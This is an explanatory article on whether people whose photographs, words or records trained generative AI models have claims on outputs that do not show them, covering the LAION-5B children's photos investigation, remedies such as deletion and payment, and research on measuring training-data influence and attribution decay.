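# Do AI outputs implicate the people in the training data when no likeness is reproduced?

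## What does it mean for an output to come from a person's data?

Generative AI models produce new images, text, sound or video after training on very large collections of material. Much of that material is about real people, including photographs of them, recordings of their voices, things they wrote and records that others kept. A *data subject* is a living person whom a piece of data is about, which here means anyone whose image, voice, words or records were used to train a model. Most of what a model generates shows none of these people recognisably. Whether they still have a moral or legal claim on such outputs is disputed, and the answer depends partly on the technical question of how training data influences an output.

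In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers have used to train popular image generators. One showed a two-year-old touching the fingers of her newborn sister, and the accompanying text gave both children's names and the hospital where the baby was born. Many of the pictures came from family blogs and video-sharing sites, and few people had ever seen them. The organisation had checked fewer than 6,000 of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries, or less than 0.0001 percent, so the true number is probably far higher. In *AI models illegally training on real children*, Roytburg (2024) quotes Hye Jung Han, the researcher behind the finding, as saying that the photographs "absolutely contributed" to a model's ability to produce realistic images of Brazilian children, including sexually explicit ones.

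"Contributed" could mean several things here. In its written statement, Human Rights Watch makes a different claim from Han's. It says that the presence of Brazilian children in the dataset contributes to this ability, which is a claim about the pictures of them as a group. A model trained on no pictures of Brazilian children might well draw them badly, but it doesn't follow that the actual model would draw them any worse without these 170 photographs, let alone without the one of the two sisters.

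The same statement mentions at least 85 Brazilian girls who reported that classmates had turned photographs from the girls' social media profiles into sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images of a real person). Each image came from the data of both the girl it shows, whose photograph a classmate fed into the tool, and everyone whose pictures were used to train the tool. The girl has a plain grievance, which would be just as strong if she had never been in any training set. It is much less obvious what the others can complain of.

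### How training and generation work

A generative model is a neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. These start out random, so the output is meaningless at first. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) uses a common comparison, likening these adjustments to turning knobs and dials.

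In its simplest form, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out, one step of training is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k \, \frac{1}{|B_k|} \sum_{i \in B_k} \nabla_\theta \, \ell_i(\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ stands for all the weights after $k$ steps, $B_k$ for a small random batch of examples, and $\ell_i$ for the error on example $i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell_i$ gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the other way, and $\eta_k$ sets how far. The sum is the important part for a data subject because her photograph enters as one term in an average. The resulting change spreads across the weights, with no record of which part was due to her. Each step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so the effect of her photograph also depends on which photographs came before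 and after it.

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are *diffusion models*. During training, the software adds random noise to a captioned picture, and the network has to predict that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, explains that generation runs this process backwards, starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. The user's text, or *prompt*, steers each step. The same prompt produces a different picture if the starting noise is different. The software does not look up any training photographs during generation, so any influence a photograph has must come through the network's weights.

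Text generators are trained on a different task, predicting the next word (strictly a *token*, a word or piece of a word). Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the token that actually came next in the training text. To write, the system computes a probability for every token it knows, draws one at random from the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats. Aboulalaâ explains that using only the frequencies observed in the training texts would give any new sentence a probability of zero. A model can write new sentences because training pools evidence from similar contexts, but this pooling also makes it hard to say whose words influenced a given sentence. The pooling isn't complete, since models sometimes retain particular examples closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call *memorization*.

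The Brazilian photographs may not have gone through this process at all. LAION-5B consists of captions and links to pictures, as its maintainer, the German nonprofit LAION (2024), stresses, so a developer has to download each picture and gets nothing where the link has died. Developers also use only parts of the dataset. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the first stage of that model's training used the part with English captions. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports 2.32 billion pairs in that part. At the card's batch size of 2,048 images, the stage's 237,000 steps covered about 485 million images, or roughly a fifth of the English part at most. The second stage used 170 million high-resolution pictures from the whole dataset. A small family snapshot with a Portuguese caption would have entered neither stage.

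Developers of newer models are even more selective. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 137 million text-image pairs from several public datasets, including LAION-2B, so the developers must have filtered out the great majority of LAION-2B. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Uni* (2026), from October, also lists LAION-2B in a final mix of 127 million images. Finding a photograph in LAION-5B therefore shows only that a model could have trained on it. Supporting Han's "absolutely" would require the download records or training logs of a particular model.

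### Five relations between a person and an output

Tracing an output back to training data requires choosing what to count as a single *source*, such as one image, all images of one person, or all works of one artist. *Attribution* is the task of finding which sources are responsible for a given output, and to what degree. The choice of source can change the answer, because 3,000 photographs of an actor may together affect an output a good deal even if no single photograph does.

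Suppose that Marta, who sells fruit at a market in Recife, is in one photograph in a training set. She could stand in any of these relations to a picture that the model generates:

- The output reproduces her: someone asks for a fruit seller and gets Marta's face.
- The output evokes her recognisably: the face is a stranger's, but the tattoo on the forearm and the hand-painted sign are Marta's, and her neighbours know at once who it is.
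- The output would have differed without her data: the seller resembles nobody in particular, but if Marta's photograph had been missing from training, the same prompt and the same noise would have given a noticeably different picture.
- The output depends on a group to which she belongs: the scene looks like Recife because thousands of people there were in the data, though leaving out any one of them would have made no visible difference.
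- She was merely in the training set: someone asks for a drawing of a bicycle pump, and Marta's photograph was among the millions that the model trained on.

An output that reproduces or evokes Marta contains her *likeness*, a depiction or imitation by which a particular person can be recognised. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) reviews more than a century of disputes over likeness and concludes that likeness depends on viewers' judgement, because no objective trait determines it. In one case, a man complained that the rapper Cardi B had put his back tattoos on a model whose face was out of sight. The paper explicitly excludes pictures that use someone's traits without identifying anyone. For those pictures, the difficult question is whether Marta has a claim if the picture would have been different without her, if it depends on people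 like her, or if it merely came from a model trained on her photograph.

A likeness in an output doesn't prove that the person was in the training data. The Brazilian schoolgirls appeared in deepfakes because classmates supplied their photographs, and a generated face can resemble a living person by coincidence. A person's data may also have influenced an output that doesn't resemble her.

"Would have differed" also needs a threshold. Taking one photograph out of a batch changes the weights slightly, and slightly different weights will usually change some pixel somewhere, even in the bicycle pump. Strictly speaking, then, removing almost any one person's data would have changed almost every output. The phrase is useful only if we specify how large a difference counts and who or what judges it. Researchers have found that the difference made by removing any one source shrinks as the training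 set grows, a pattern known as *attribution decay*.

Some evidence that outputs depend on a group's pictures comes from developers. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on an image generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, says that pictures of people make up about 13 percent of the training data and are essential for generating realistic and varied humans. CompVis reports that Stable Diffusion covers other communities poorly because its training captions were mostly English, and that its outputs often default to white and Western cultures. These are informed judgements, since neither developer tested them by removing a group's pictures and retraining. They still make the written claim from Human Rights Watch plausible, much more so than Han's claim about the 170 photographs.

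The difference between a group's influence on a model and one member's influence may shrink when the group is small. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024), a companion to the Brazilian investigation, describes photographs whose captions identify children as Anangu, Tiwi or Warlpiri, among other First Nations peoples. If a dataset holds only a few dozen pictures of a people, each one could have a real effect on how a model depicts them, an argument that doesn't hold for the average picture of a smiling toddler.

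### What people object to, and what they ask for

Some objections are to collecting people's data and training on it, whatever the model later produces. The Australian investigation found a close-up of two boys pulling faces, taken from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The video's creator had set it to "unlisted", which kept it out of the site's search results, and YouTube's terms prohibit most scraping of people's faces. If scraping the video wronged the boys, that wrong was complete before any model generated an image.

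Other objections are to the continued use of a model whose weights someone's data helped to set. Human Rights Watch argues that current models cannot forget what they trained on, and that this threatens First Nations peoples in particular, many of whom restrict the reproduction of photographs of the dead during mourning. As stated, the worry applies only if the model can reproduce the dead person's likeness or something close to it. A broader objection is that nobody should use a model whose weights were shaped by those photographs. This would apply even if the model couldn't reproduce the likeness, but it needs a reason why shaping the weights matters in itself.

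Other objections are to particular outputs, such as a deepfake, or a sexualised picture of a nonexistent child made by a tool trained on photographs of real children.

A person can have a claim about a model's training but none about its outputs. In a submission to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a preliminary ban, issued by Brazil's data protection authority in July 2024, on Meta training AI on its Brazilian users' personal data. One of the authority's arguments was *purpose limitation*, the principle that whoever holds data shared for one purpose may not freely use it for another. On this argument, a Facebook user who posted holiday pictures for her friends has a complaint as soon as Meta trains on them. Her complaint about the training is just as strong if the finished model generates a million images, none of which resembles her or would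 have looked any different without her pictures. But purpose limitation gives her no grounds to object to those images. To object to them, she needs a further premise, such as that nobody may keep the products of a wrongful process.

People also want different remedies. One is a *veto*, the power to refuse the use of one's data. For children, Human Rights Watch wants an outright ban on scraping, because it thinks that neither they nor their guardians can meaningfully consent to this kind of technology. It repeated the demand in *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (July 2026), while Australia was still drafting its privacy code for children.

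*Deletion* can mean removal from a dataset or from a model. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset without the children's photographs that Human Rights Watch had reported. Human Rights Watch welcomed the removal in *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) but pointed out that it did not affect models already trained on the old version.

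*Payment* may mean a fee for use, which is due whether or not anyone was harmed, or compensation for harm. The U.S. Copyright Office asks whether developers need copyright owners' consent or owe them compensation, but the person in a photograph often doesn't own the copyright, which normally belongs first to whoever took the photograph. Human Rights Watch asks for redress for children who suffer harm, which would leave out a child whose photograph had no effect.

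*Acknowledgement* is an admission that someone's data was used or that its use was wrong. The LAION case suggests that this can be harder to get than deletion, even though an admission sounds like the easiest remedy. Human Rights Watch read LAION's removal of the links as acknowledging the seriousness of the harm to 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. LAION counted 399 reported links, said it could confirm private information behind only some of them, and said it removed the rest as a precaution.

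These remedies also require different evidence. A family that wants a photograph removed from a dataset needs to show only that it is there. If the family instead wanted a share of the revenue proportional to the photograph's influence, someone would have to measure how much it changed the model's outputs.

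## How is one person's influence on an output measured?

Researchers usually define a photograph's influence using a *leave-one-out test*. They train one model on the whole dataset and another on the same data without that photograph, then give both the same prompt. The photograph's influence is the difference between the two models' outputs. To measure a person's influence instead, a tester would remove everything that shows her.

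Two image generators can also start from the same noise, which makes a difference between their pictures less likely to be due to chance. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) rely on an earlier finding in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, that diffusion models trained separately on the same data turn the same noise into very similar pictures. So if the fruit seller looks very different when Marta's photograph is removed from the training data, the photograph is a plausible cause.

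The tester must also choose what to compare. One option is the pixels of the two pictures. Another is the *loss*, the model's error when it reconstructs the original output, which should be higher for a model that lacked the important photographs. Both methods give a single number. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Attributing How, Not Just Which* that one number hides what a training example contributed. For a generated watercolour of a dog, one training picture may have supplied the dog and another the watercolour style, yet both could get the same score.

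The main problem with the test is that every source needs its own retrained model. The second stage of Stable Diffusion's training used 170 million pictures, so testing each one would take 170 million more training runs. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, ran the test for just ten groups of thumbnail-sized images, which took almost 208 hours. Nearly all the methods below are attempts to estimate the result without retraining.

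### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the best-known estimate from statistics into machine learning. Suppose that training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

where $\ell(z_i;\theta)$ is the loss on example $z_i$. Now add $\epsilon$ times the loss on one example $z$ to this average. If $\epsilon$ is $-1/n$, the addition cancels the term for $z$, which amounts to removing it from the training set. Call the new best weights $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. The slope at a minimum is zero, so

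$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives the rate at which the weights move as $z$ counts for more:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse. Multiplying the rate by $-1/n$ estimates how far the weights move when $z$ is gone. What matters to a data subject is some quantity $f$ that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a particular output. Applying the chain rule gives the *influence function*, here in the form used by Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*:

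$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

The left side is the result of the leave-one-out test, where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the weights after training without $z$. On the right side, $\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$ is the direction in which removing $z$ would push the weights. $H^{-1}$ scales this movement. Where the average loss curves steeply, the weights barely move, because moving them would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by $\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}$ picks out the part of the movement that affects $f$, and the factor $1/n$ appears because each example has weight $1/n$ in the average loss.

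An average height is the simplest possible "model". Take four people who are 160, 165, 170 and 185 cm tall. There is one weight, $\theta$, and the loss on a person of height $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$. The value that minimises the average loss is the mean, 170 cm. Let $f$ be the mean itself, so that both $\nabla f$ and $H$ equal 1. The gradient of the loss on the tallest person is $170 - 185 = -15$, and the influence function estimates that removing this person will change the mean by

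$$\frac{1}{4}\times 1\times 1\times(-15) = -3.75 \text{ cm}$$

The true change is $-5$ cm, since the other three people average 165 cm. The estimate of $-3.75$ cm understates the change because the formula keeps $H$ fixed, whereas removing the tallest person removes a quarter of $H$. Dividing $-3.75$ by the remaining three quarters gives $-5$. This error is negligible in a large group. With 1,000 people and the same deviation of 15 cm, the estimate and the true change are both about $-0.015$ cm.

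The person who is exactly 170 cm tall has no influence, because the mean stays the same without them. Neural networks show a similar pattern. Koh and Liang point out that examples with a high training loss get more influence, so outliers can dominate. Deng and colleagues mention a related criticism, that the formula ranks examples as uninfluential if the model already predicts them confidently. A typical photograph of a market stall would therefore tend to score low, even though the model may have learned how a market stall looks from typical photographs taken together.

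### Resemblance is not influence

Another approach, which takes much less computation, is to search the training data for the pictures that look most like the output. A separate neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the software ranks training pictures by how close their numbers are to the output's, which takes seconds. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, compare small patches of the pictures instead and report results close to those of methods that use the model's gradients. Their method needs the training data but not the model, which would help an outsider if the developer refused access to the model.

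A photograph can resemble an output without having influenced it. It may never have been in the training set. Or the set may hold a hundred near-identical shots of the same stall, so that leaving out any one of them would change the output very little. A similar training example can even make an output less likely. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found that some of the 7s in the training data made it less confident that a new 7 was a 7. Comparing pixels would have missed this, because it counts every similar picture of a 7 as helpful.

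### Unlearning an output, or a group

*Unlearning* means adjusting a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on something. Unlearning each training image separately would still be far too slow, so Wang and colleagues make the model unlearn the generated picture instead. They adjust the weights to raise the loss on that picture, while penalizing changes that would damage the rest of what the model has learned. They then treat the training images that the adjusted model reconstructs worse than before as the influential ones. Each output needs only one round of unlearning, although checking the whole training set afterwards is still slow. The method can also work on parts of a picture, such as tracing a stop sign and a motorcycle in the same image to different photographs.

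These methods score single images, but a claim may concern all the pictures of a person or a people. Adding up the single scores can give a total far from the group's actual effect. In the example of the four heights, removing the person of 170 cm changes the mean by 0, and removing the person of 185 cm changes it by $-5$ cm. Removing both changes it by $-7.5$ cm, because the mean of the other two is 162.5 cm, so removing the person of 170 cm lowers the mean by 2.5 cm if the tallest person has already been removed. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a correction for such interactions, which brought the estimates closer to the true values in linear models.

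Murata and colleagues, at Sony, estimate group effects directly. Their method, GUDA, makes a copy of the finished model for each group, has the copy unlearn that group, and measures how much less probable the output becomes. On the ten groups of thumbnails, GUDA identified the same most influential group as actual retraining for 72.7 percent of outputs, and took about two hours instead of 208. For similarity search, the figure was 66.2 percent. For the best method that added up single-image scores, it was 71.6 percent, so the problem with adding up single-image scores was small in this test, where the groups were clearly distinct classes of object.

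Artistic styles were harder to attribute. Among 16 styles, GUDA picked the same top style as retraining for 45.6 percent of outputs, compared with 33.8 percent for similarity. That is far better than guessing, but still wrong more than half the time. The retraining started from an already trained Stable Diffusion model, so the result leaves out whatever that model had already learned about each style. Neither experiment grouped the training data by individual person.

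### How researchers check the estimates

The most direct way to check a method is to remove the sources it identifies and retrain the model. Wang and colleagues did this with a generator trained on 118,287 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, they used every method to find the most influential photographs, removed the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000, and trained a new model from scratch. A better method should cause a larger rise in the new model's loss on the original picture. The table gives that rise in thousandths.

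| How the removed photographs were chosen | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Similarity (DINO image features) | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| TRAK, a variant of influence functions | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| D-TRAK, a modified TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning the output | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

Removing 4,000 random photographs had no more effect than removing 500, so most of that 3.5 probably comes from training a new model. Only the effect beyond that reflects the influence of the chosen photographs. When 4,000 photographs were removed, choosing them by similarity worked better than choosing them with TRAK, so resemblance can help identify a large set of influential pictures even though it is unreliable for a single one. The ranking of the methods also depends on how the effect is measured. Removing the photographs chosen by D-TRAK changed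 the pixels of the regenerated picture more than removing those chosen by unlearning, and nobody fully understands why D-TRAK works so well.

A more common check is the *linear datamodeling score*. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and record the value of $f$, for instance the loss on one output. They then predict the value for each subset by adding up the scores that the method gave to the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values. It is 1 if the method puts all the subsets in the right order and around 0 if it does no better than chance.

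This check has a weakness for a claim by one person, because a method can score well by being right about the examples with large effects, even if it is badly wrong about an ordinary snapshot with a tiny effect. The score also depends only on the order of the subsets, so a method can get every effect wrong by a factor of ten and still score 1. That error would matter a great deal to anyone calculating a payment.

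### Are influence functions fragile?

The derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss is *convex* (roughly, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Both assumptions hold for the average height. But a deep network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. Koh and Liang knew this, and reported that the estimates were still useful in a small network.

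Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far that success extends. They trained small networks to classify iris flowers and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The rank correlation was 0.97 if training included *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, but only 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates much worse. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, even the results of leave-one-out retraining were noisy, which is a problem for every method because no estimate can consistently match results that vary between runs.

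Some of the replies question the target. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, went back over the earlier experiments and examined the procedures that researchers use to validate influence functions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the gap between estimate and retraining into five parts:

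- Retraining starts from random weights, while the formula describes a change that starts from the finished ones.
- Researchers usually add a *damping* term to make the Hessian invertible, which also keeps the estimated weights close to the finished ones.
- Training normally stops early, so some of the change after retraining comes from further training and has nothing to do with the missing example.
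- The formula extends a slope in a straight line, as in the height example.
- Software only approximates the inverse Hessian, because computing it exactly is impossible for a large network.

The first three accounted for most of the gap. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how the finished model would change if it had to do without one example while keeping its other predictions much the same, which is different from retraining without that example. But the starting point can't explain the poor iris results, because Basu and colleagues also started retraining from the finished weights in that experiment.

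This reply justifies using the method for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. Whether it helps a data subject depends on her question. If she wants her photograph's effect removed from an existing model, she needs to know how that model would change. But if she claims that the developer could not have made this picture without her, the relevant comparison is with a model that was never trained on her data, and the gap remains for that claim.

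Influence is also hard to measure because the same data can produce different models, depending on the random starting weights and order of the examples. According to *f-INE* (2025), influence functions and two other common methods give inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changes. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose estimating how an example changes the whole range of models that training could produce. They found examples that drastically alter this range while leaving the average unchanged. They also derived influence functions within this framework without assuming convexity, which better justifies using them on deep networks.

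Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead remove chance from training by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples. They ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Their software works backwards through the training run. At each step, it computes how counting each example in that batch slightly more or less would have changed the final result, and adds up these effects over all the steps. The total for each example is the exact slope that earlier methods approximated.

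When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 percent portions of a small image classifier's training data, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It scored 0.97 for the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, where the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes about right. It still extends the slope in a straight line, so it would also give $-3.75$ for the four heights, and it becomes less accurate as the removed share grows. That error should be negligible when the removed data comes from one person in a large dataset.

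So influence functions need not be fragile if someone computes them properly. But MAGIC requires a suitably smooth training process and the exact training run, which an outsider rarely has. Analyzing each output also takes three to five times as much computing as training the model did. The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning, a short second round of training, and not the much larger first round in which most people's data would have entered. The result also applies to only one random order of the training data. With another order, Marta's photograph might have had more or less influence on the output for the same prompt. That seems acceptable if her claim is about an existing picture, since only one model produced it.

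### Finding the sources of a chatbot's answer

Researchers can test attribution for text by controlling which documents contain a fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts or points of grammar. For cases that a model got right only if it had trained on those sentences, they checked whether influence functions would find the sentences. On average, the sentences scored higher than other text. For facts, however, at most 35 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences were direct sources, meaning they mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26 percent.

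Many of the other top-ranked sentences mentioned only one half. Some were fragments, such as a dateline with a city's name, which probably ranked high because of how the researchers adjusted for length. But not all of these are mistakes. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on facts that its training data covered reasonably well, so it must have learned a good deal from indirect evidence. A low share of direct sources may therefore mean either that the method failed or that the model drew on scattered mentions. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on such scores could lead to unfair compensation.

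In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) set a more practical task, which is to find the document in a collection that supports a given answer. To be sure which document was correct, they used other language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about things that don't exist. They further trained nine open models on these articles and on reworded versions of them, then asked each model questions that only the invented articles could answer.

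Li and colleagues use *Recall@10*, the percentage of answers for which the ten top-ranked documents include at least one valid source, meaning the original article or a reworded version that keeps the facts. The best ordinary search methods averaged 37.3% across the nine models. (An abstract of the work on Microsoft's website gives 35.0%, from a comparison with seven search methods instead of eleven.) Li and colleagues also trained a ranking model for this task, partly on decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but left out or altered the facts that mattered. It placed a valid source in the top ten for 52.2% of answers.

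The average includes a Recall@10 of 77.2 for plain questions but only 17.7 for indirect ones that shared few words with the source. The conditions were also favourable. Every true source was in the collection, and each invented fact came from one article and its variants, whereas facts about a real person may be spread over hundreds of pages.

Even a correct match does not establish influence in the leave-one-out sense. The nine models had also trained on the reworded versions, so any of the models might have given the same answer without the original article. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence of support, not a definitive causal claim. Such a ranking may be enough for someone who wants to know where a statement about her could have come from, but it would not show whether the model would have produced the statement without that page.

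## How much does one person change what a large model generates?

Retraining a model without each source in turn is too slow, and estimates of a source's influence can be wrong. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) avoided both problems by building image generators from which they could remove any source after training. They found that a single source has less effect on what the model generates as the training set grows, which they called attribution decay.

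### Removing a source without retraining

The generator is a *diffusion ensemble*, a group of separately trained diffusion models. At each step of generation, the software averages their predictions. Each model was trained on a different part of the data, so removing a source only requires switching off the models trained on it.

The difficulty is to do this without losing other sources too. Dai and Gifford give each source a different code of 0s and 1s, with one digit per member. A 1 means that the member trains on that source, and all codes contain the same number of 1s. With four members and two 1s per code, there are six possible codes: 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. If Marta's code is 1100, switching off the first two members removes her. Every other code has a 1 in the third or fourth place, so at least one remaining member has trained on each of the other sources. This works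 for any number of members, because two different codes with the same number of 1s cannot have all their 1s in the same places.

The number of available codes grows quickly with the number of ensemble members. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the study, most ensembles had 22 members, each trained on about half the data. That allows 705,432 codes, so 22 training runs can replace hundreds of thousands.

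Two details qualify the claim that the removal is exact. Switching off members shifts the balance among the other sources. Without Marta, both remaining members have seen source 0011 but only one has seen each of the others, so a picture may change slightly for reasons unrelated to her. If anything, this would make her influence look larger than it is. Some ensembles also compressed the pictures with a ready-made part of Stable Diffusion, which may have been trained on some of the same images. To avoid this, Dai and Gifford trained their own compressor for some of the ensembles.

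### The counterfactual radius

To test a generated picture, Dai and Gifford remove each source in turn and generate the picture again from the same prompt and noise. They call the resulting collection the picture's *counterfactual universe*. For a model trained on the work of 744 artists, it contains 744 alternative pictures, each made without one of the artists. The *counterfactual radius* is the distance from the original picture to the most different alternative:

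$$R(y) = \max_i \; d(y,\, y_{-i})$$

Here $y$ is the original picture, $y_{-i}$ is the picture generated without source $i$, and $d$ measures how different two pictures are. A small radius means that removing any single source would have changed the picture only a little. Dai and Gifford measured difference mainly in two ways, by comparing pixels and by using OpenCLIP, a neural network that represents what a picture shows.

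They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, clothing, celebrity photographs and artworks. A source was a single image in 16 ensembles, all images of one person in six, and all works by one artist in two. For each ensemble, they averaged the radius of 25 to 100 generated images.

The average radius followed an inverse power law, so each doubling of the training set divides the radius by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, the size of the training set explains most of the variation in how much the pixels change ($R^2 = 0.85$) but less of the variation in how much the meaning changes ($R^2 = 0.59$). Other causes, such as the type of picture, account for the remaining two fifths or so of the variation in meaning.

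The decay also appeared when a source was a whole person. Between the smallest and largest training sets of people, the radius fell by both measures, with a *p*-value below $10^{-53}$, which rules out chance but doesn't measure how far the radius fell. Dai and Gifford conclude that with enough data, attributing a generated person to any real person in the training set becomes infeasible. According to the earlier version, the 162,770 celebrity photographs show 8,192 people, or about 20 photographs each, so leaving out one person removed only about 0.01 percent of the data.

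In one of Dai and Gifford's examples, the model was trained on 1,336 artworks, and the training image closest to its output was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting probably by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. When they removed all of Campin's works, the model generated a significantly different picture. In another example, the model was trained on 50,000 artworks, and the closest match was *View of Castel Gandolfo* by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works left the output largely unchanged.

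Dai and Gifford also tested whether a radius could be exactly zero. Tiny fluctuations make this practically impossible for ordinary pictures, so they trained an ensemble on digits in pure black and white. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical, pixel for pixel, whichever source was removed. According to the earlier version, the sources in this test were 190 random groups of about 316 images, so removing hundreds of images at once did not change those 14. But each removal switched off only two of the ensemble's 20 members, which made an identical result more likely. The 14 are also only 0.4 percent of the generated digits, so the "often" in the study's title depends on treating small changes as no change. Dai and Gifford accept that how small a change must be to count as none depends on the context.

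### When the closest match is the wrong one

The Jones example shows that similarity can be misleading. To find out how often this happens, Dai and Gifford attributed each generated picture to the source of the most similar training image. They then removed that source, generated the picture again and repeated the search. If the search still returned the removed source, the attribution must have been wrong, because that source could not have influenced the new picture.

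An attribution can also change by accident, so they compared the result with removing a random other source. The *false attribution rate* is

$$\text{FAR} = \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

where $p_1$ is the share of attributions that stay the same without the attributed source, and $p_2$ is the share that stay the same without a random one. If these were 60 and 80 percent, for example, the rate would be 75 percent.

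Ensembles trained on more data had higher rates. To separate the effect of training set size from the effect of picture type, Dai and Gifford trained two more series of 62 ensembles, one on digits and one on clothing. In both series, the rate rose with almost every increase in training set size, but it rose faster in one than in the other. A person who finds her photograph at the top of a similarity search therefore has weaker evidence of influence if the model is large.

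### What else could explain the decay?

Dai and Gifford ran several checks, and the radius shrank with more data in all of them.

| Check | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Retrain 1,282 ordinary models on 256 or 1,024 digits, leaving out each image in turn | The decay comes from switching off parts of an ensemble |
| Divide the digits into 96 groups and always remove one group | One source simply becomes a smaller share of the data |
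| Use text prompts, with 712 to 162,770 celebrity photographs | The decay affects only models that generate without instructions |
| Train on 10,627 and 162,770 photographs for the same number of passes | Models depend more on images in small sets because they see each one more often |
| Compare pictures with two further measures | The decay depends on how one measures difference |

In the check with 96 groups, one group was about three images in the smallest set and 85 in the largest, yet removing the 85 changed the generated pictures less than removing the three. This fits Dai and Gifford's conjecture that large datasets contain the same useful features many times over, so other images can make up for the missing ones.

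The retraining check is the most direct, and it gave the same result when Dai and Gifford repeated it with pictures of clothing. But it was small in scale, as each of the 1,282 models trained on at most 1,024 images. The earlier version also compares two methods of measuring influence, using models trained on 384 images. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, Dai and Gifford listed the eight most influential and the eight most similar training images. The lists overlapped for 272 pictures when Dai and Gifford measured influence by switching off members and for 283 when they retrained, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The two methods therefore behave alike on average, though this doesn't show that they agree about any particular image.

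### Does the result apply to commercial models?

The largest ensemble trained on about a thousandth as many images as the second stage of Stable Diffusion. In an earlier version of their paper, Dai and Gifford extrapolated the trend to 100 million images and predicted a radius too small to notice. 100 million is far beyond the dataset sizes they tested, but the trend suggests that each person has even less influence in commercial models.

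A picture may be less replaceable than the dataset's total size suggests, however. A web dataset covers far more subjects than a collection of celebrity faces, so the output for a prompt about a fruit market in Recife may depend on only a few hundred relevant pictures. Attribution decay also describes only typical outputs, and Dai and Gifford point out that commercial models sometimes produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million.

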